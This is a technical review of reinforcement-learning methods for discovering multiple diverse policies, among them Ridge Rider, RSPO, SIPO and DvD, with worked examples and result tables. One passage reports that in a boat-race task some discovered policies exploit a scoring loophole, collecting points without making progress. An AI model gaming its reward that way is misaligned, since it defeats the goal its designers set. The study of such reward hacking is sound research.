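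This game's curvatures can be calculated by hand. Suppose each player has one parameter per lever, and both start with probabilities that give every lever the same expected payoff. These probabilities are inversely proportional to the levers' payoffs: 15 per cent for the 0.6 lever, 11 per cent for each 0.8 lever and 9 per cent for each of the others. The negative eigenvalues of the loss at this point are −0.0127, −0.0100, −0.0095 and −0.0080, the last of which occurs six times. The most negative belongs to a ridge that leads to the 0.6 lever, the next two concern the two 0.8 levers, and the repeated one concerns the seven levers that pay 1.

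The repetition comes from symmetry. Exchanging two of the seven levers for both players changes neither the loss nor the starting policy, so it also leaves the curvature unchanged. Exchanging the levers in an eigenvector $v$ therefore gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. In general, if a problem with $n$ parameters has $N$ interchangeable groups of $m$ parameters each, and $N$ is more than 2, the Hessian at a point unchanged by these exchanges has at most $n - m(N-2)$ distinct eigenvalues. This problem has 20 parameters and seven groups of two, so the limit is 10. The actual number is nine, counting zero and the positive eigenvalues.

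The saving is that the search can explore one ridge from each group of equals. In the lever game, one ride replaces six.

Repeated eigenvalues also help strangers coordinate. Equal eigenvalues appear in an arbitrary order that varies between runs, while a unique eigenvalue keeps the same position. Two players can therefore each run Ridge Rider several times and adopt the fingerprint that scores best in cross-play, when agents from separate runs play together. They must agree on this algorithm beforehand but do not need to know the game's symmetries. In 25 runs, repeated five times, the first ridge led to the 0.6 lever and earned the full 0.6. Pacchiano and colleagues describe the next two ridges as a 50–50 bet on the 0.8 levers and the rest as a jumble, which agrees with the eigenvalues above.

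### Tests on trees and digits

The main test in reinforcement learning used binary trees. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each node, and receives either 10 or −1 at the end of its path. Each endpoint worth 10 counts as a separate solution, which makes it easy to count the solutions a method finds. Parker-Holder and colleagues generated 20 random trees at each of the depths 4, 6, 8 and 10. The policy was a table, and the return and its derivatives were computed exactly. At each branching point, Ridge Rider followed the eigenvectors with the six most negative eigenvalues. It was limited to 100,000 steps and adjusted the step size to stay on the ridge.

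Ridge Rider often found more than 90 per cent of the solutions. With the same number of steps, gradient descent never found more than half, whether it started from random points or from the saddle. Following random directions from the saddle also did badly.

In further runs, using a fixed step size made the results worse, and also keeping the original eigenvector instead of updating it made them worse still. Even this reduced version beat gradient descent and random directions. On trees of depth 12, following fixed eigenvectors was competitive with the full method, so for trees most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of starting directions and little from updating them.

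The opposite was true of a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The approximate version reached about 98 per cent accuracy, but without updates to the eigenvector it never exceeded 90 per cent, even after a large search over settings. Following random directions that improved the loss kept accuracy below 30 per cent. The order in which the network learned the digits also depended on the ridge: it learned 0 and 1 first on the ridges with the most negative curvature, and 8 first on those ranked beyond about the thirtieth.

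Only one experiment estimated the Hessian from experience, as an agent in a realistic environment would have to. It used ten trees of the same kind at each depth, with 100 sampled episodes for each estimate and Loaded DiCE, a formula that keeps second-derivative estimates accurate. Ridge Rider clearly beat a standard actor-critic method (policy-gradient training with a learned estimate of future return) at depths 4 and 6 and gained less on larger trees. Parker-Holder and colleagues call this result only indicative because the problem is so small.

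The experiment closest to the CoinRun problem, where two outcomes coincide in training, uses Colored MNIST, an image classification task. The network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each image is also red or green, and the colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test. A network that relies on colour therefore does better in training than one that relies on the digit's shape, but does very badly in the test.

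| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Best possible using the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

Standard training learned to rely on colour. Ridge Rider mostly avoided this, though it performed worse than invariant risk minimization, a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Ridge Rider's figures are averages over 30 runs at the best point of the ride, after nine steps.

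This test used a modified version of Ridge Rider that split the network in two and trained the first part so that the second had an eigenvector with the same negative eigenvalue in both training environments. The method could therefore use the fact that colour's reliability differs between the environments, which is the one fact that identifies colour as the spurious cue. The result is not evidence that the curvature of a single loss can separate colour from shape, let alone one learned goal from another.

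### Games with several losses

The lever game has only one loss, because both players get the same payoff. When players have different losses, the method breaks down. Suppose player A controls $x$ and tries to minimise $xy$, while player B controls $y$ and tries to minimise $-xy$. If both follow their own gradients, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \alpha x,$$

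which carry the players round the origin in a slowly widening spiral. The matrix that takes the place of the Hessian, called the game Hessian, is

$$\hat H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers $\pm i$, so the updates rotate every real direction and leave no ridge to follow. This cannot happen with a single loss, because its Hessian is symmetric and therefore has only real eigenvalues.

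Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, extended the method to such cases as Generalized Ridge Rider. They look for bifurcations, where a small change in the parameters leads training to a very different outcome. With one loss, the relevant bifurcations are saddles, and minimizing the size of the gradient can find them. Rotation adds other kinds, such as Hopf bifurcations, which need not lie near a stationary point. In one of their test games, a Hopf bifurcation separates the two solutions with no saddle nearby, so branching from Ridge Rider's starting point doesn't reach both.

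A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two training runs move apart if they start almost at the same point. Let $\omega_0$ be the starting parameters of all the players together and $d$ a small displacement, scaled to length 1. Each training step $j$ stretches or shrinks displacements according to a matrix $A_j$, which for plain gradient steps is $I - \alpha\hat H$. The exponent for a run of $k$ steps is the average logarithm of the squared stretch:

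$$\hat\lambda_k(\omega_0, d) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \log \|A_j d\|^2.$$

On the two-parameter surface, again with $\alpha = 0.1$, the terms at the origin are 0.67 along $x$ and 0.19 along $y$, so runs that start there separate. At the minimum $(1, 0)$ they are −3.2 and −0.21, so nearby runs come together.

Generalized Ridge Rider adjusts $\omega_0$ by gradient ascent to maximize the largest exponent, which tends to peak on the boundary between two outcomes. It then branches in both directions along the $d$ that separates runs fastest and continues each branch with an ordinary training method. The runs have to be short, because over an infinite run the exponent is the same everywhere within the region that leads to one solution, so the gradient there would be zero. For a single loss at a saddle, the fastest-separating direction is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, as in Ridge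 Rider.

The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual defection gives a loss of 2 and mutual cooperation a loss of 1. Generalized Ridge Rider found both outcomes with at most 20 branches. Twenty random starts of simultaneous gradient descent gave only losses of about 2. Twenty random starts of LOLA, a training method that takes account of how the opponent learns, gave losses between 1 and 1.4. When Ridge Rider branched from an untuned random point, every branch led to defection, so the search for a bifurcation was important. Still, running both of the simpler methods would also have found both outcomes.

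Lorraine and colleagues acknowledge that searching for Lyapunov exponents may be overkill with a single loss. But one of their techniques still helps in that case. They estimate the largest eigenvalues of $I - \alpha H$, which correspond to the most negative eigenvalues of $H$. When they repeated the MNIST experiment with a budget of 100,000 Hessian-vector products, this technique raised the accuracy from 83 to 89 per cent.

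### Noise, cost and objections

Outside small trees, the Hessian of the return has to be estimated from sampled episodes, and the estimates are very noisy. Zhou and colleagues warn that these estimates can be extremely inaccurate in complex problems. They tried Ridge Rider on their landmark task, stag-hunt games, simulated robots and StarCraft, and it basically diverged in all four. They left it out of their comparisons and gave no scores, so it is hard to judge how much tuning might have helped.

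*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) gives an idea of how many samples are needed to estimate the Hessian. It studied two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, on twelve simulated control tasks, and used a million state–action pairs to get a precise Hessian for PPO, compared with 100 short episodes in the tree test. A few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. The directions of high curvature changed fairly slowly during training, which is encouraging for any method that tracks them. But the study dealt with the largest eigenvalues, whereas Ridge Rider needs the negative ones, and the gaps between eigenvalues that its theorems rely on are likely to be tiny near zero.

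Computing every eigenvector also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and the exact version of Ridge Rider does so after every step. The approximate version avoids this, but its methods work best at the extremes of the spectrum. Parker-Holder and colleagues say that harder problems will require better ways to find eigenvalues in the interior and follow their ridges. The number of branches also grows quickly. Following six eigenvectors in both directions at three successive branching points produces $12^3$, or 1,728, paths.

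The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues had more basic doubts. One thought the condition in Theorem 1 might not hold in practice, because the gradient and the eigenvectors keep changing and nothing forces them to stay aligned. Another noted that the paper's illustration starts from a maximum, as the example above does, although the text specifies a saddle.

The most serious objection is that different ridges need not lead to different solutions. One reviewer followed ridges on random cubic surfaces with two parameters and found that they sometimes separated and sometimes met. The reviewer also asked whether random downhill directions would work as well. The published paper includes that comparison, and the eigenvectors did better on both the depth-12 trees and MNIST, but this does not settle whether ridges separate in general. If ridges can meet, the user has to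 compare the final policies to know how many distinct solutions the method found. On the trees, this only requires checking which end point the agent reaches, but in a robot task the user would again have to choose a diversity measure and a threshold.

### Curvature in deep reinforcement learning since 2022

No published work since 2022 appears to use Ridge Rider to find several policies in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a large neural network. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) restates the method as background. Other researchers use the Hessian to train a single policy. For example, *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) estimates the Hessian within a small space of recent gradient directions and uses it to adjust the updates of SAC. With this change, SAC learned from fewer interactions on average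 across six simulated control tasks.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest relative of Ridge Rider that does look for alternative policies. The method starts from a trained policy and moves in directions where the curvature is close to zero, so that an estimate of the return hardly changes. Among these directions, it prioritizes those that change the policy's actions most. After small moves it corrects any drift, and it recomputes the flat directions when the old ones no longer fit.

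Huang and colleagues tried this on a simulated fly that must find the source of a smell in the wind. The original policy surged straight into the plume of scent and swept from side to side when it lost the plume. The new policy followed the plume's edge. Its return was comparable, and it did better than the original when the scent was sparse or the wind changed direction.

They also used a boat race on a small grid, which has a known loophole. The boat is meant to go round the track, but it earns 3 points each time it enters a marked tile clockwise, so it can collect points by stepping on and off one tile. The researchers trained ten policies on actual progress, and all ten went round the track. They then searched for different behaviour that kept the points the same. The three policies that ended up furthest from their originals used the loophole and made no net progress.

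These policies are larger and more realistic than a table for a binary tree, but the search is local and checks the return only on a limited set of states. On the two-parameter surface, the search would find nothing from $(1, 0)$, where the curvatures are 8 and 1, so no direction is flat. Huang and colleagues suggest alternating it with a wider search.

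## Adding one new policy at a time

Sequential methods begin each search afresh but keep a record of what earlier runs found. The first policy comes from ordinary training. The algorithm then freezes it as a reference policy and trains a second policy, which must differ from the first by at least the novelty threshold $\delta$. The third must differ from both, and so on. In round $k$ the algorithm solves

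$$\pi_k = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } D(\pi, \pi_j) \ge \delta \ \text{ for every } j < k.$$

Only one policy changes during each round. In a search for ten policies, even the last round has only nine constraints, all of which refer to policies that are already fixed. The user also doesn't have to choose the number of policies in advance. The main difficulty is enforcing the constraints with a training method that can only maximise rewards.

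### The trouble with a novelty bonus

The simplest approach is to add the difference to the objective:

$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_{j<k} \beta_j D(\pi, \pi_j).$$

Suppose a task has three solutions. The first, already found, has a return of 1.1. The second has a return of 1 and differs from the first by 5. The third spends much of its time on odd movements, has a return of 0.5 and differs from the first by 20. A constrained search that requires a difference of at least 5 picks the second solution. A search with a diversity bonus picks the second only if the bonus weight $\beta$ is between 0.02 and 0.033. With a smaller weight, the search picks the first solution again, and with a larger one it picks the third. If the first solution had a return of 1.2, no weight would select the second.

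Zhou and colleagues add that a bonus at every step can change the rewards so much that the final policy is no longer a local optimum of the task. Reducing the bonus's weights during training would help, but every new reference policy adds another weight to tune and more sampling noise.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, point out that a novelty bonus works against early learning. A new policy starts out behaving randomly, so it already differs from every trained policy. To improve, it has to become more like them, for example by learning to stay upright. Results also differ significantly depending on whether the bonus is the difference between policies or the exponential of that difference, although both rank policies in the same order.

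A bonus can still work in simple tasks. Masood and Doshi-Velez reward each new policy for its squared maximum mean discrepancy from the most similar earlier policy, with a weight of 1 throughout. On a plane with four symmetrically placed goals, four policies trained this way together reached all four goals. In a task with an obstacle, their method found both routes around it, while ten ordinary restarts found only one.

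They also trained four treatment policies on records of 9,860 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure. The policies tended to use different doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs but had nearly the same estimated value, about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians' own decisions. It isn't possible to tell from the records alone whether such a small difference would benefit patients.

### Combining gradients and ending episodes early

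Zhang, Yu and Turk (2019), in *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks*, keep the two gradients separate so that they don't have to choose a weight. For each earlier policy, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses short sequences of states and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs sequences accurately when they resemble its training data, so a large error indicates new behaviour. The novelty reward depends on the smallest error among all the autoencoders.

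If the task gradient and the novelty gradient are less than 90 degrees apart, the policy moves along the line that bisects the angle between them. This direction does not depend on the scale of either reward. If the gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the part of the task gradient that would reduce novelty:

$$g = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{novel}}}{\|g_{\text{novel}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{novel}}.$$

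For example, if $g_{\text{task}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{novel}} = (-1, 1)$, the update direction is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A small step in this direction raises the return and leaves novelty roughly unchanged.

In a maze with four arms, this method found all four in each of five trials. Ordinary restarts found 1.4 on average, and a weighted sum of the rewards found 3.8 with the best of several weights. The gap was wider in a task where a robot arm had to reach out of a box and the direct path ran into a wall. On average, 2.4 of the method's five policies succeeded, compared with 1.2 for the weighted sum and 0.2 for restarts. The first policies often failed, but later ones avoided the same dead ends.

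The method has trouble when two good solutions begin the same way. If every route through a maze starts in one corridor, the novelty reward discourages the new policy from entering it.

Sun and colleagues treat novelty as a constraint. Their algorithm tracks the average difference between the new policy's actions and those of the closest reference policy, and ends the episode if this difference falls below a threshold. It can exempt the first steps, such as the first 20, so that solutions can share an opening. The agent trains on the task reward alone, but loses later rewards if it acts too much like a reference policy. This works only if those rewards are positive on balance. In a task that penalizes every step, ending early would benefit the agent. Zhou and colleagues also object that the method doesn't use the rejected behaviour to guide exploration, so it may need too many samples in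 hard tasks.

*Diversity for Contingency* (2023) applies the constraint in every state. The new policy may take only actions that are unlikely under all earlier policies, and the algorithm redraws an action until one qualifies. This avoids any trade-off between return and novelty, but if every solution has to go through the same doorway, the constraint could make that doorway very hard to pass.

### Reward switching

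Reward-switching policy optimization (RSPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, accepts or rejects whole trajectories. It first computes how unlikely a trajectory's actions are under each reference policy, $\mathrm{NLL}_j(\tau) = -\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is the quantity that the cross-entropy measure averages. Let $\phi_j(\tau)$ be 1 if $\mathrm{NLL}_j(\tau) \ge \delta_j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(\tau)$ be the product of all the $\phi_j(\tau)$. The trajectory filter then maximises

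$$J_{\text{filter}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\phi(\tau)\, R(\tau)\big],$$

so a trajectory that is too close to any reference policy earns nothing.

Early in training the filter may reject almost everything, which leaves little to learn from. RSPO therefore gives rejected trajectories an intrinsic reward for being different. The reward at each step is

$$r_t^{\text{RSPO}} = \phi(\tau)\, r_t + \lambda \sum_{j<k} \big(1 - \phi_j(\tau)\big)\, r_j^{\text{int}}(s_t, a_t).$$

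RSPO can use two kinds of intrinsic reward. The default is $-\log \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is large for actions the reference policy $\pi_j$ would rarely take. The other is the prediction error $(f_j(s_t, a_t) - r_t)^2$ of a network $f_j$ trained on episodes from $\pi_j$ to predict the task reward. This error tends to be small in situations $\pi_j$ often visits and large where the rewards are unfamiliar. The second reward helps when many policies take different actions but follow the same strategy. In one stag-hunt game, RSPO found the best equilibrium only when it used both rewards.

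The table follows two trajectories through the update. All the numbers are invented. The example uses one reference policy, $\delta = 6$, $\lambda = 0.1$, and only the default intrinsic reward.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's probabilities for the four actions | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Result of the filter | accepted | rejected |
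| Task rewards | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.3 |
| Rewards used in training | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.23, 0.01 |

Trajectory A reaches its goal through actions that are unlikely under the reference policy, so it keeps its task reward. Trajectory B reaches a better goal but follows nearly the same route as the reference policy, so it loses its task reward of 1.3. It gets a total of 0.27 instead, mostly for the third action, which the reference policy would rarely take. Over many episodes, rewarding such actions makes them more common and moves later trajectories towards the threshold.

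The weight $\lambda$ must be small. If it were 0.2, a trajectory just below the threshold would earn almost 1.2, which is more than trajectory A earns, and the policy might converge to that trajectory.

Once all trajectories pass, the intrinsic rewards disappear and training continues on the task reward alone, which is the main advantage over a permanent bonus.

With several reference policies, a trajectory that is too close to even one of them loses all its task reward and receives an intrinsic reward only for differing from the policies it is too close to. The intrinsic reward can therefore jump from one trajectory to the next. In runs with ten or more rounds, Zhou and colleagues smooth it by replacing each $\phi_j$ in the second term with its average over the batch. They also scale each threshold $\delta_j$ to its reference policy, as explained above.

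Zhou and colleagues prove that the filter and the switching objective (for a small enough $\lambda$) solve a stricter version of the constrained problem, in which every trajectory, not just the average, must pass the threshold. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise a rejected trajectory could be worth more than an accepted one. It also assumes that the task has as many optimal policies as the user wants to find, all far enough apart. Many tasks do not meet the second condition, including the hard version of the landmark task, where each landmark gives a different reward. For these tasks, the support for RSPO is experimental.

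### Results with landmarks and in StarCraft

In 4-Goals, the four-landmark task, Zhou and colleagues allowed each method seven policies and repeated the test with five seeds. RSPO found all four landmarks within four rounds at every difficulty level, even without intrinsic rewards. Masood and Doshi-Velez's method found all four landmarks in four of the five runs when the landmarks were fixed. When their positions varied, it did no better than restarts.

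In the hard version, only RSPO reached the smallest landmark, which gives the highest reward. The methods that didn't reach it included three that train several behaviours together and one that explores by seeking unfamiliar states. When Zhou and colleagues replaced RSPO's switch with a permanent cross-entropy bonus, the best policy went to the second-largest landmark. Both versions used the same diversity measure, so the improvement came from the switch.

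The StarCraft II tests used two maps. On the easy one, two marines fight a zealot, which can attack only at close range. On the hard one, two colossi, large machines that can walk over cliffs, fight 64 zerglings. Each method produced four policies, and the researchers counted how many looked different:

| Method | Marines | Colossi |
|---|---|---|
| RSPO | 4 | 4 |
| Restarts | 2 | 2 |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | 2 | 2 |
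| Population with a cross-entropy bonus | 3 | 2 |
| Population with a trajectory-diversity bonus | 1 | 3 |

In one of RSPO's strategies, one colossus blocks a mountain pass and draws the enemy's fire while the other shoots from a distance. In another, both colossi shoot from a cliff and keep the enemies wandering below. After two more rounds, RSPO had found six strategies on this map, with a median win rate of 98.4 per cent.

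An attack from the left and its mirror image from the right count as two strategies in these totals. Another table in the same paper lists only one strategy for restarts on the colossus map. RSPO still has the highest count in both tables.

### What sequential search gives up

A sequential search is greedy, because it takes the best policy available at each step regardless of what this rules out later. Suppose policies are points on a line and $D$ is the distance between them. The points −1, 0 and 1 have returns of 1, 1.1 and 1, and every other point has a return of 0.2. A joint search for two policies with $\delta = 2$ chooses −1 and 1, for a total of 2. A sequential search takes 0 first, which rules out −1 and 1, so its second policy has a return of 0.2 and the total is 1.3. With $\delta = 1$, the sequential search can take 0 and then 1, for a total of 2.1.

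Fu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever $D$ is a true distance. A sequential search with threshold $\delta/2$ then achieves at least as high a total return as the best joint solution with threshold $\delta$.

This is because each policy already chosen can block at most one policy in the joint solution. If it blocked two, both would be less than $\delta/2$ from it and therefore less than $\delta$ from each other, which would violate the joint problem's distance constraint. When the sequential search chooses its $k$-th policy, the $k-1$ earlier ones therefore block at most $k-1$ of the $k$ best policies in the joint solution. At least one is still available, so the new policy is at least as good as the $k$-th best joint policy.

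The theorem assumes that every round finds the best policy allowed, which no practical training method can guarantee. It also does not apply to RSPO's cross-entropy, which is not a true distance.

In practice, joint training may end up further from its own optimum. Fu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a navigation task, measuring the distance between the policies' final positions. With four landmarks, sequential training found 3.5 of them on average and joint training found 2.0. With five landmarks, sequential training found 4.5 and joint training found 2.2.

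### SIPO: adjusting the price of similarity

Fu and colleagues combine sequential search with their state-distance measures in an algorithm called State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO). Instead of rejecting trajectories, it uses a Lagrangian, which turns each constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

$$\min_\pi \ \max_{0 \le \lambda_j \le \Lambda} \ -J(\pi) - \sum_{j<k} \lambda_j \big(D(\pi, \pi_j) - \delta\big).$$

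Each multiplier $\lambda_j$ acts as a price for being too similar to reference policy $j$. It starts at zero, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm changes it to

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j + \eta\,\big(\delta - D(\pi, \pi_j)\big),$$

keeping the result between 0 and $\Lambda$. To take invented numbers again, let $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. If the new policy is only 0.4 from the reference policy, the price rises by 0.06 per batch. If the distance grows to 1.2, the price falls by 0.02 per batch. A policy that stays beyond the threshold eventually pays nothing and trains on the task reward alone.

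The algorithm trains the policy on the task reward plus the state-distance rewards given earlier, each multiplied by its current $\lambda_j$. It works on two time scales. Each $\lambda_j$ has a much higher learning rate than the policy (0.1 compared with 0.0005 in the experiments), so it can adjust before the policy has changed much.

Fu and colleagues prove that SIPO approaches a stationary point if the return and the distance change smoothly with the policy, but that point may be a poor solution. Because the Lagrange multipliers are capped at $\Lambda$, a policy can also fall short of the distance threshold by up to $1/\Lambda$ if returns lie between 0 and 1. The experiments used a cap of 10, which allows a shortfall of 0.1. The football thresholds were all below 0.1, so the proof does not guarantee any difference between the policies there.

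The football tests counted distinct passing routes among four policies, averaged over three seeds:

| Drill | SIPO, kernel | SIPO, Wasserstein | Masood and Doshi-Velez | RSPO | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Corner kick | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

When only four policies are trained, restarts do nearly as well as SIPO in the smallest drill. When Fu and colleagues trained ten policies in that drill, SIPO's Wasserstein version found 5.7 routes on average, compared with 3.7 for Masood and Doshi-Velez's method and 2.3 for RSPO. It was also the only method to find the one-two, in which a player passes to a teammate, runs past the defender and gets the ball back, and it did so in every seed.

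The extra variety lowered win rates. The Wasserstein version's policies won 82, 41 and 56 per cent of their games in the three drills, compared with 92, 50 and 71 per cent for policies from ordinary training.

Adjusting the multipliers during training was important. With fixed multipliers, SIPO found one strategy in the smallest drill and did not converge in the others. Replacing the multipliers with an RSPO-style filter reduced the strategy counts to 1.3, 1.0 and 1.0. However, both this version and RSPO itself might do better with proper tuning, since this version kept the settings chosen for SIPO and RSPO ran with settings from a StarCraft map.

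In StarCraft, Fu and colleagues pooled the states visited by all four policies and estimated their entropy, which measures how spread out the states are. SIPO's kernel version scored highest on both maps. On the marine map it scored 0.038 and RSPO scored 0.032. On the colossus map it scored 0.072 and the runner-up scored 0.070, though one of the paper's tables lists the runner-up as RSPO and another lists it as Masood and Doshi-Velez's method. SIPO's Wasserstein version scored 0.056 on the colossus map.

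### Order, boundaries and cost

The results of a sequential search depend on what it happens to find first. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, the ice hockey study, a new agent gets no reward for a goal if it uses the same type of shot as an earlier strategy from within two metres of that strategy's average position. Twenty ordinary training runs produced only two ways of scoring. Ten rounds with this rule found both of these and eight more. However, a second run with another seed found its strategies in a different order, and each run found at least one that the other missed.

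The record of earlier policies can also be incomplete. One hockey agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were taken from outside the two-metre circle around its average shooting position, so later agents could still earn rewards for repeating those shots.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a new policy may end up exactly on the constraint boundary, where $D = \delta$, and then might not be a local optimum. One way to check would be to continue training it without the constraint, since a policy that isn't a local optimum should drift back towards the reference policy.

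Falling returns can be a sign of this problem. On a simulated one-legged hopper, RSPO's average return fell from 1,741 for the first policy to 841 for the fifth. But the return may also have fallen because the search had already found the good ways to hop.

Each added policy lengthens the search because rounds have to run one after another, so extra computers cannot save time by training several policies at once. Each round also requires more comparisons than the last. SIPO, for instance, needs another multiplier and another estimate of future reward for every reference policy, and the Wasserstein version also needs another network. In the hockey study, 30 rounds took 48 hours on one computer.

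### Knowing when to stop

None of these methods provides a way to know when it has found every solution. Zhou and colleagues note that a round can fail by breaking the constraint or returning to a strategy already on the list. A failed round may mean that no new strategies remain, or only that training did not find one.

In the hockey study, the first ten rounds all produced strategies that scored in at least 10 per cent of attempts, but eleven of the next twenty did not. The researchers stopped after round 30 because new strategies had become rare, with only three in the last eleven rounds. Rounds 27, 28 and 29 failed, but round 30 produced another strategy.

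## Training a population to spread apart

Population methods train all the policies at once. The user fixes their number $M$ in advance, and a single objective covers the whole set:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M} \ \sum_{i=1}^{M} J(\pi_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Div}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M).$$

Training a population together lets every policy move away from the others, whereas a sequential search can move only the newest one. The difficulty is finding a score $\mathrm{Div}$ that measures the diversity of the whole set, not just the differences between pairs of policies.

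### Why average distance is a poor score

The average distance between pairs of policies, the obvious measure of spread, can be higher for two pairs of duplicates than for four different policies. Suppose that a number between 0 and 1 describes each policy's behaviour. If four policies sit at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the six distances between them add up to 3.33. If two sit at 0 and two at 1, the six distances add up to 4.

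Parker-Holder and colleagues give an example with five equally good policies, each described by two moves. Four of them form the corners of a square and the fifth lies at its centre. Replacing the fifth with a second copy of a corner raises the total pairwise distance from 19.3 to 20.5, even though only four distinct policies remain. Older methods that used the average pairwise distance also updated one agent at a time, which can make agents cycle between the same few behaviours.

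### Diversity via determinants

Diversity via determinants (DvD), the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, first turns each policy into a list $\phi(\pi)$ of the actions it takes in a sample of states. In most of the experiments the sample was 20 states, drawn at random from recent experience and redrawn every 20 iterations. A kernel then gives the similarity of each pair of lists, and the score is the determinant of the matrix of similarities:

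$$K_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(\pi_i)-\phi(\pi_j)\|^2}{2l^2}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Div} = \det K.$$

One can picture each policy as an arrow of length 1, with $K_{ij}$ as the cosine of the angle between arrows $i$ and $j$. The determinant is the square of the volume of the box that the arrows span. It is 1 if all the arrows are at right angles to each other and 0 if two of them coincide, because the box is then flat.

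For three policies with similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\det K = 1 - a^2 - b^2 - c^2 + 2abc.$$

Similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 give a determinant of $1 - 0.25 - 0.01 - 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.74$. If the first two policies are identical, then $a = 1$ and $b = c$, and the determinant is 0 however far away the third policy is. Average similarity can rank populations in the opposite order. Two identical policies and a third with similarity 0 to both have an average similarity of 1/3 and a determinant of 0. Three policies with pairwise similarities of 0.5 have an average of 1/2 and a determinant of 0.5. Choosing the population with the lower average would therefore favour the one with the duplicate.

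An appendix to the paper states that for three policies close together, the determinant is roughly proportional to the sum of their squared distances. This cannot be right, because when only two of the three coincide, the determinant is zero but the sum is positive. The squared-distance terms cancel, leaving (with $l = 1$) about four times the squared area of the triangle between the three policies.

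Theorem 3.3 in the paper gives conditions under which only a population of $M$ distinct optimal policies maximises the objective. The task must have finitely many states and actions and at least $M$ distinct optimal policies. Every other policy's return must be more than $\Delta$ below the optimum, and the diversity weight $\lambda$ must satisfy $0 < \lambda < \Delta$. Replacing an optimal policy with a worse one then lowers the return by more than $\Delta$, but raises the diversity term by at most $\lambda$ because the determinant lies between 0 and 1. Among populations of optimal policies, any duplicate reduces the determinant to 0.

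These conditions are strict. The gap exists only for deterministic policies, because a stochastic policy can err so rarely that its return is almost optimal. On the five-by-five grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, a two-move detour lowers the return by about 0.09, so $\lambda$ would have to be smaller than that. Under the theorem, two policies also count as distinct if they act differently in any state, even one that neither visits. The theorem describes the best population but does not show that training will find it.

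DvD chooses between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ by Thompson sampling, a method for repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. For each weight, the algorithm keeps a beta distribution over the probability that an update with that weight will raise the return. Both distributions start as Beta(1, 1), which treats all probabilities as equally likely. Before each update, the algorithm draws a number from each distribution and uses the weight with the higher draw. If the return rises, it adds 1 to the first parameter of that weight's distribution; otherwise, it adds 1 to the second. After six successes in eight tries, the distribution is Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7. The other weight can still get the higher draw, so the algorithm keeps testing both.

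This worked better than a constant weight of 0.5 in all five tasks where Parker-Holder and colleagues compared them. However, the algorithm evaluates each weight by the return alone. That suits exploration, their main purpose, but it is a drawback for a user who wants several solutions, because the algorithm may drop the diversity term as soon as that term stops raising the return.

### What DvD achieved

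Parker-Holder and colleagues built one version of DvD on evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters to estimate which direction increases the return. In the first test, a point has to reach a goal behind a wall, and its reward is the negative distance to the goal. Heading straight for the goal ends at the wall with a return of about −800. Going round the wall is worse at first but eventually brings the return above −600. With five agents, DvD got round the wall in all ten seeds. Ordinary evolution strategies and a novelty-search method that rewards average distance both failed.

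The next test used populations of three with two simulated robots, Cheetah and Ant, in tasks designed to reward running either forwards or backwards. DvD learned both directions with each robot. Without a diversity term, Cheetah learned only to run backwards and Ant learned neither direction. Because the two solutions were known in advance, this result is easier to verify than a claim that two gaits look different. It shows that a population can divide known solutions among its members, but not that DvD finds solutions nobody had planned for.

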